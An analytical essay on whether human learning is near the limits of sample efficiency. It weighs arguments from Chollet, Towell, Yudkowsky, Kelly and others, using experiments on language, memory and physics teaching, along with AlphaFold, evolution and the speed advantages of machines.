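The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could not look after himself but knew more than fifteen languages. They taught him and a group of students an invented language, Epun, with some rules unlike those of any human language. One rule marked emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of the sentence, whatever that word was. Human grammars depend on phrases rather than on counting words. Neither Christopher nor the students worked out the rule from examples.

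The rule is very short, and the students could certainly count to three. They apparently didn't consider counting because they were treating Epun as a language. If so, their bias suited real languages but kept them from finding a simple pattern that real languages don't use.

Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers small parts of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules. One invented rule made a sentence negative by placing the word for "no" after the third word. The researchers explained the rules, and people learned to apply both the real and the invented ones. As they improved on the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language. It did not increase in the same way with the invented rules. People therefore seem able to learn an unnatural grammar by other means once someone tells them the rule.

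A bias against grammar rules that count words need not come from human evolution. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models on altered versions of English, including some that placed a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than these versions, although nobody had built a human grammar into them.

### Does the theorem guarantee weakness?

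All of these experiments test particular patterns, but Towell thinks mathematics alone can settle whether human inductive biases are general. He accepts that Chollet's ball is round in the dimensions evolution tested, but writes that "NFL guarantees it is flat in dimensions evolution did not test."

The eight oatmeal rules show why this does not follow. A learner that considers all eight performs perfectly on each of them and does worse only on irregular functions that nobody needs. Suppose that this learner evolved in ancestors who encountered only four of the rules: always tasty, never tasty, tasty if hot and tasty if not hot. It would be just as good at the other four, which depend on colour and smell.

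Evolution might also have produced a learner that considers only the four tested rules and cannot learn the others. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem. The outcome depends on biology, for instance on whether the easiest brain to build for the tested rules can also learn the others.

Towell therefore needs an empirical claim in place of the guarantee. He would have to identify a class of problems that people learn slowly, show that another learner with the same starting knowledge needs much less data, and show that the problems matter. For the class, he suggests problems in which many variables interact, so that looking at a few at a time does not reveal the pattern.

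Odd-or-even rules are the purest case of this. If three features matter, knowing any two of them tells the learner nothing about the answer. Shepard and his colleagues' experiment supports Towell, because people found this type hardest. But if a few readings are wrong, no known method can practically solve large problems of this kind without an enormous number of examples. People may therefore share this weakness with all practical learners, in which case it would not be a sign of a narrow human niche.

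### Mathematics and physics

People have also learned many subjects that evolution did not select them to learn, which would have been impossible if human biases were useless outside ancestral problems. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unsigned draft essay, gives programming languages, mathematics and the theory of relativity as examples. A reply to the 2014 forum post makes the same argument, citing the hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, in which people have become specialists.

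This is strong evidence against Towell's guarantee and the narrowest versions of LeCun's view, but much weaker evidence that people learn these subjects efficiently. Students find Newton's laws of motion hard to learn, even though the laws are short and describe things students have seen all their lives. In 1998, Richard Hake compared test results from before and after 62 introductory physics courses, with 6,542 students in total. Courses taught mainly by lectures achieved on average only 23 per cent of the possible improvement, while courses in which students worked through problems and got immediate feedback achieved 48 per cent.

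One explanation is that students start with a prior suited to everyday life, where friction stops anything that isn't being pushed. That prior conflicts with Newton's first law, which says that a moving object keeps moving unless a force acts on it. A defender of Chollet can point out that better teaching doubled the improvement, so much of the difficulty came from poor lessons. But the lectures covered the same laws, so an ideal learner would have needed less help from the teacher.

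The list of human achievements is also a biased sample, because people develop the subjects they can make progress in. Another reply to the 2014 post suggests that people can learn a new field if they can map it onto a way of thinking they already have. For example, students learn negative numbers as places on a line, and physicists draw forces as arrows. On this view, people could learn an enormous range of subjects and still be poor at any they cannot map onto a familiar way of thinking. Goldfeder and colleagues say people feel that their intelligence is general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

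Machines can help find those blind spots. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina from about 284,000 patients. It learned to tell men's eyes from women's with high accuracy, which eye doctors had not known how to do. People had missed this pattern, but that does not show that they learn it inefficiently, because the network had far more labelled examples than any doctor. A fair comparison would give people and a program the same few hundred labelled photographs and test both on new ones.

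## If people were near the limit, how much room would be left above them?

Even if no mind could learn from much less data than people do, machines could still outperform people by a wide margin. The size of that margin depends mostly on the machines' speed, memory and number, and on how far people can get the same advantages from their tools. Chollet had argued against runaway machine intelligence in 2017, long before his post about the ball, but for different reasons.

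### Chollet's 2017 essay

In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet accepted that civilisation might eventually build a mind more intelligent than any one person. He denied that this mind could then rapidly improve itself, because he saw a brain as only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He thought the environment was the bottleneck on human intelligence. If so, a better brain would help little even if human brains were far from optimal.

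He also cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that there is no general intelligence. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a person in being human. In a reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but argued that some learners are more general than others in the world we live in. His example was predicting a series of coin tosses.

One predictor always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of

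$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after M heads and N tails. It starts at one half, and after four heads and no tails it gives heads a chance of 5/6. The table shows each predictor's total surprise, in bits, over 200 tosses:

| Predictor | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Always 73% | 234 | 168 | 358 | 282 |
| Laplace's rule | 204 | 172 | 78 | 188 |

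Laplace's rule does only 4 bits worse on the 73 per cent coin than the predictor made for that coin, and 280 bits better than the same predictor on the 7 per cent coin. It does not detect the repeating pattern in the last column, which a person would soon see. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that can be produced by a program much shorter than the data. Yudkowsky concludes that people are more general than Laplace's rule and less general than Solomonoff induction.

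This is a good answer to Chollet's use of the theorem, but Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't show how much people lose by being less general than the ideal. The patterns people miss might be rare, or might take too long for any physical machine to find.

Chollet also doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky replies that the brain's expectations about its body might be strong without being fixed. He compares them to a Laplace predictor that starts as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already come up, so its first estimate of the chance of heads is 73 per cent. If the coin actually lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the estimate is still 13 per cent after 1,000 tosses and about 8 per cent after 10,000. An ordinary Laplace predictor reaches 7 per cent within the first thousand. A badly fitting prior can therefore make a learner need much more data without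 stopping it from learning.

Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, so a superhuman mind wouldn't either. Yudkowsky answers that all people have nearly the same brain design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. The differences between people are therefore weak evidence about what a different design could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that people would fail too. Yudkowsky is right that Chollet's inference fails, but this doesn't show that a much better design exists.

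### Equal efficiency, unequal results

If people are near the limit, needing less experience to reach the same skill would usually bring only small gains. In many statistical problems, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a learner that gets 10 per cent more out of each sample has an error only about 5 per cent smaller. The gain is larger in a race. If the number of computers infected by a worm doubles every hour, a defender who needs ten hours of data to stop it instead of eleven halves the number of infected computers.

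But a learner at the limit can still fall far behind another learner at the same limit. A commenter on the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* suggests that proven mathematical limits would hold back even a superintelligence, giving sorting as an example. No method that works by comparing pairs can guarantee to sort a million names in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. A person using the best possible method and making one comparison a second would need about seven months without sleep. A computer making 100 million comparisons a second would need about a fifth of a second for the same number of comparisons.

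The same is true of learning. Suppose no learner can learn to read a certain kind of medical scan from fewer than 10,000 examples, and a radiologist needs exactly that many. She studies 10 a day for 250 days a year, so she takes four years. A machine that also needs 10,000 but works a thousand times as fast finishes in one working day, if the scans are already on file.

Speed doesn't help if the scans haven't been made yet. In a hospital that produces 10 a day, the machine would also need four years. But a thousand copies in a thousand similar hospitals would see 10,000 scans on the first day, and if they can pool what they learn, every copy would have the skill by that evening. A thousand radiologists in the same hospitals would each need four years, because they can't copy skills directly from one another.

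| | Radiologists | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Scans needed to learn the skill | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time for one learner, scans on file | 4 years | 1 day |
| Time for 1,000 learners, new scans | 4 years | 1 day |
| Scans used by 1,000 learners | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Time to learn ten such skills, scans on file | 40 years | 10 days |

By the end of those 40 years, the radiologist would also have forgotten much of what she learned first, while a machine that forgot nothing would still have all ten skills. Even if she could learn from half as many scans, which the limit makes impossible, she would save only two years per skill.

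Thinking a thousand times as fast gives a learner less than a thousandfold advantage when it has to wait for events in the world. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a blog post that argues against Chollet, compares such delays to Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times as fast makes the project only about ten times as fast. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would make progress perhaps 50 times as fast. This would require that waiting take up no more than 2 per cent of researchers' time at present, unless the faster researchers switched to quicker experiments, as he expects they would. They couldn't do so for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

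Adding more minds may also help machines more than it helps people. Chollet wrote that scientific progress has been roughly linear. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human bureaucracy. He points to a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum. People share their thoughts slowly, in words, so a thousand brains are far less than a thousand times as useful as one. One game is weak evidence for this, but speech is slow, and machines could exchange what they learn directly.

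### Borrowing the advantages

Chollet expects people to get most of these advantages from external tools. He has a good case for memory and calculation, since anyone with a phone can store more text than they could memorise and multiply faster than any mathematician. Some philosophers count such tools as part of the mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold explain that, on this view, a tool can become as essential to a person's thinking as their brain. They describe a range of AI "extenders", from separate systems that a person consults occasionally to processes that work almost as part of the person.

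But a tool has to communicate with its user through her eyes and fingers. Suppose a doctor has a database of a million case reports of 500 words each. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take her nearly four years without a break. She can search for a particular disease in a second, but only if she already suspects it. A machine with the reports in its own memory could compare each new patient with all of them.

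She could instead ask an AI system to read the reports and suggest a diagnosis. She would gain its speed and memory, but only because it would be doing the work. If tools include machines that think, it is trivially true that people can match machines by using tools, and we learn nothing about people from it. It is more useful to ask what the person adds. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but programs have improved so much that a human partner now rarely helps.

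### Relating many things at once

Towell calls the point about external tools the weakest part of Chollet's argument. A notebook can hold 500 variables, he writes, but its owner can still think about the relationships among only about seven of them at a time. She therefore won't see a pattern that involves all 500 but doesn't show up in any group of seven.

Seven is probably too high. It comes from a 1956 paper by George Miller, who noted that people can repeat back a list of about seven items. In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or grouping the items and put the limit at about four. Kirsten Adam, Edward Vogel and Edward Awh (2017) briefly showed people six coloured squares and asked them to report every colour. People typically knew about three and guessed the rest. Other researchers think there is no fixed limit and that memory for each item becomes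 vaguer as people try to remember more items.

Towell's argument is about relating items rather than storing them, and a 2005 experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues more directly tested how well people do this. They asked 30 people experienced in interpreting data to read bar charts in which the effect of one variable depended on others. For example, a preference for fresh cake over frozen might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on the icing. People did worse with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

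Training can raise the limit. In a 1980 study, a student practised memorising digits for over a year and a half and increased the number he could recall from 7 to 79, mostly by grouping them into running times he already knew. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could recall only about six. Experts can similarly treat a combination of many things as a single item, but only after learning the combination.

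Towell also accepts that the unconscious mind can handle very complex patterns. He suggests that a pattern too complex to put into words reaches consciousness as a feeling, such as a mechanic's hunch that an engine is about to fail. If he is right, people can sometimes detect a pattern across many variables without being able to explain it. His account of hunches is speculative, but face recognition certainly depends on many features at once and doesn't seem limited to four.

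His claim about the notebook is too strong. The lamp could depend on 60 of its 120 switches, but someone working through error-free readings on paper adds only two settings at a time and never has to hold the whole pattern in mind.

If she has no such method and has to check every combination, the number of steps quickly becomes hopeless. With 500 variables and one second per combination, she would need:

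| Variables per combination | Number of combinations | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 124,750 | 35 hours |
| 3 | 20.7 million | 8 months |
| 7 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 47 million years |

More time can make up for a small capacity, but sometimes the time needed is absurdly long. Antikythera's *Generality* suggests that the greatest advantage of a big brain may be that it does many things quickly and in parallel that would otherwise take slow, step-by-step thought. The *Portia* jumping spider can plan a detour to its prey with a tiny brain, but it takes a long time to do so.

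### What AlphaFold shows

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose shape depends on how they all interact. Towell writes that AlphaFold succeeded by considering the whole network of interactions at once, and that the problem does not break down into small pieces.

AlphaFold's design suggests otherwise. The 2020 version keeps a large table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines each entry using triangles of amino acids. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be very far from C. A protein of 300 amino acids has 27 million such triples, counting different orders separately. AlphaFold goes through them four times in each of 48 layers, for a total of about 5 billion small steps. At one second per step, a person would need about 164 years to go through the layers once, even with enough paper and no mistakes.

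Towell is therefore right that no person could do what AlphaFold does, but this seems to be because people are too slow, not because they can't relate enough things at once. AlphaFold's main advantages are its memory for intermediate results and its speed in working through them. Chollet expects machines to have both.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known structures, together with large databases of proteins whose structures nobody knew, so its advantage wasn't sample efficiency either. In 2024, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues reported that for a similar program, OpenFold, about 10,000 structures were enough for nearly the same accuracy early in training. AlphaFold may therefore have used much more data than it needed. Nobody can compare either figure with a human one, because no person has learned to predict protein structures by studying examples alone.

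People have done surprisingly well with the right tools. In 2011, players of the computer game *Foldit* worked out the structure of a protein from a monkey virus within three weeks, after scientists had failed for more than ten years. The players used spatial reasoning, which people are good at, to rearrange parts of the protein, while the software did the harder calculations of how stable each arrangement was. This supports Chollet. But AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, far more than players could have worked out.

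Chollet could also count AlphaFold as an external tool, because biologists now look up its predictions as they would a word in a dictionary. Towell replies that biologists have to trust an answer whose reasoning they cannot follow. He thinks this is acceptable for proteins, because an experimenter can crystallise one and check the result, but would be much less acceptable for a system that gave advice on every subject, because nobody could check most of its advice.

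### Would evolution have left easy improvements?

If the human brain were easy to improve, evolution should perhaps have improved it already. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. They ask anyone who proposes a human enhancement why, if it would be an improvement, we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer. Circumstances may have changed since our ancestors evolved, evolution may have been unable to make the change, or we may want something different from what evolution selected for.

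The brain's energy needs are certainly easier to meet now than they used to be. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. If an adult who eats 2,000 calories a day had a brain that used twice as much energy, they would need another 400 calories, about as much as a large sandwich. Needing that much more food could have been fatal in a famine, but most people today could easily get it.

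Birth and childhood set limits too. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's birth canal, and the canal can't be much wider because people walk upright. The brain could do more of its growing after birth, but a longer childhood was far more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now. People also die, and their children have to learn almost everything from the beginning, which limits the time anyone can usefully spend learning.

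None of these limits applies to a machine. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million human brains, and its size isn't limited by childbirth.

It is less clear how much people would gain from bigger brains. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, gives the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability as about 0.4. If that figure is right, someone whose brain is larger than five sixths of other people's would score about 6 IQ points above average. The correlation describes differences between existing people, so it doesn't show what a brain twice the size would do.

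Evolution is also slow. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a mutation that increases the number of surviving offspring by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. People invented writing only about 200 generations ago, so evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to it. Bostrom and colleagues would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved people's ability in formal mathematics.

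Evolution can also get stuck, because it works by small steps and the first step towards an improvement can make things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, which easily becomes infected, but a smaller appendix is infected more often than a large one. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once. Evolution cannot reach some improvements in any number of steps. It probably could not have produced silicon chips, for example, even if they would have helped our ancestors think.

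Bostrom and colleagues warn that this last kind of answer works only if evolution could not have achieved the same effect in another way. This gives Chollet's defenders one of their best arguments. Evolution couldn't make a brain of silicon, but it could improve the way a brain learns from examples, and selection strongly favored this because each extra encounter with a snake or a poisonous plant could be fatal. If so, people should be closest to the limit in learning about what mattered most to their ancestors, while machines keep large advantages in speed, copying and memory. The argument is much weaker for mathematics or genetics, where nobody's survival depended on learning quickly until very recently.

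### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, doubts that machines could become much more intelligent than people. Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult* describes his thesis as the claim that superhuman AI is a myth without evidence. Kelly asks why people could not already be at or just below the maximum of intelligence. He also argues that no mind can be the best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel extended this argument by comparing mental abilities to sliders, where turning one up usually turns others down. He pointed to savants, who have one extraordinary ability and often severe difficulties elsewhere, and predicted that specialists would outcompete any general intelligence.

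*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that many of these trade-offs come from biology. Brain cells in the cortex, for example, could not be much smaller without firing at random, and nerve signals are so slow that a much bigger brain would have trouble coordinating its parts. People also spend much of their mental capacity on social life, where being likeable can be more useful than being right. Machine designers can choose different materials and a different purpose.

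The post also argues that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if abilities competed. This is weaker evidence than it looks. People with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, even though spending more on a house leaves less for a car, because some people have more money. Similarly, some people may have healthier brains that do better at everything.

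The house and car example also suggests a better reply to Kelly. Trade-offs affect how a budget can be divided, but they don't limit its size. A machine with a hundred times the memory and computing power of a brain might have to trade some ability in mathematics for ability in languages, and still be far better than any person at both. Kelly's question about where the maximum lies is reasonable, but he offers no evidence that it is near us. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), calls his argument unconvincing and says machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

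Hoel's point about specialists doesn't favour people either. If specialised machines outperform general ones in every field, they will presumably outperform people too. People would then face many superhuman specialists instead of one superhuman generalist.

### Slow learners that win

Machines don't need good sample efficiency to surpass people. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Someone who played 1,000 games a year for 40 years would play 40,000, less than a hundredth as many. But AlphaGo Zero played its games in three days, starting with only the rules, and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

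*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, was a slow learner only when measured in game time. By running many games at once, OpenAI fit 45,000 years of play into about ten months, and the program then beat the world champions.

Morning Coffee lists more recent successes. By April 2026, AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped solve some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and outperformed emergency doctors at diagnosis in a large study. The Olympiad result was not clearly superhuman, since a few of the school students competing did better. These systems had learned from far more text than any person could read, so their success is not evidence that they learn efficiently.

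It doesn't show that they would do equally well elsewhere, either. AlphaGo Zero can only play Go, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities beyond it.

Poor sample efficiency becomes a serious weakness when circumstances change. The people who learned to beat OpenAI Five could adapt after a few games, but the program could not. Similarly, in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program normally far better than any person. He used a strategy that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses, and it kept working.

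A machine can make up for learning slowly if it has plenty of data or can generate its own, as it can in a board game. It can't do this when data are scarce and nobody can simulate more. In the first days of an outbreak of an unknown disease, for example, there may be only twenty patients to learn from. If people learn almost as much from twenty cases as any mind could, a faster machine's advantage would have to come from something else, such as the information it has stored about other diseases.
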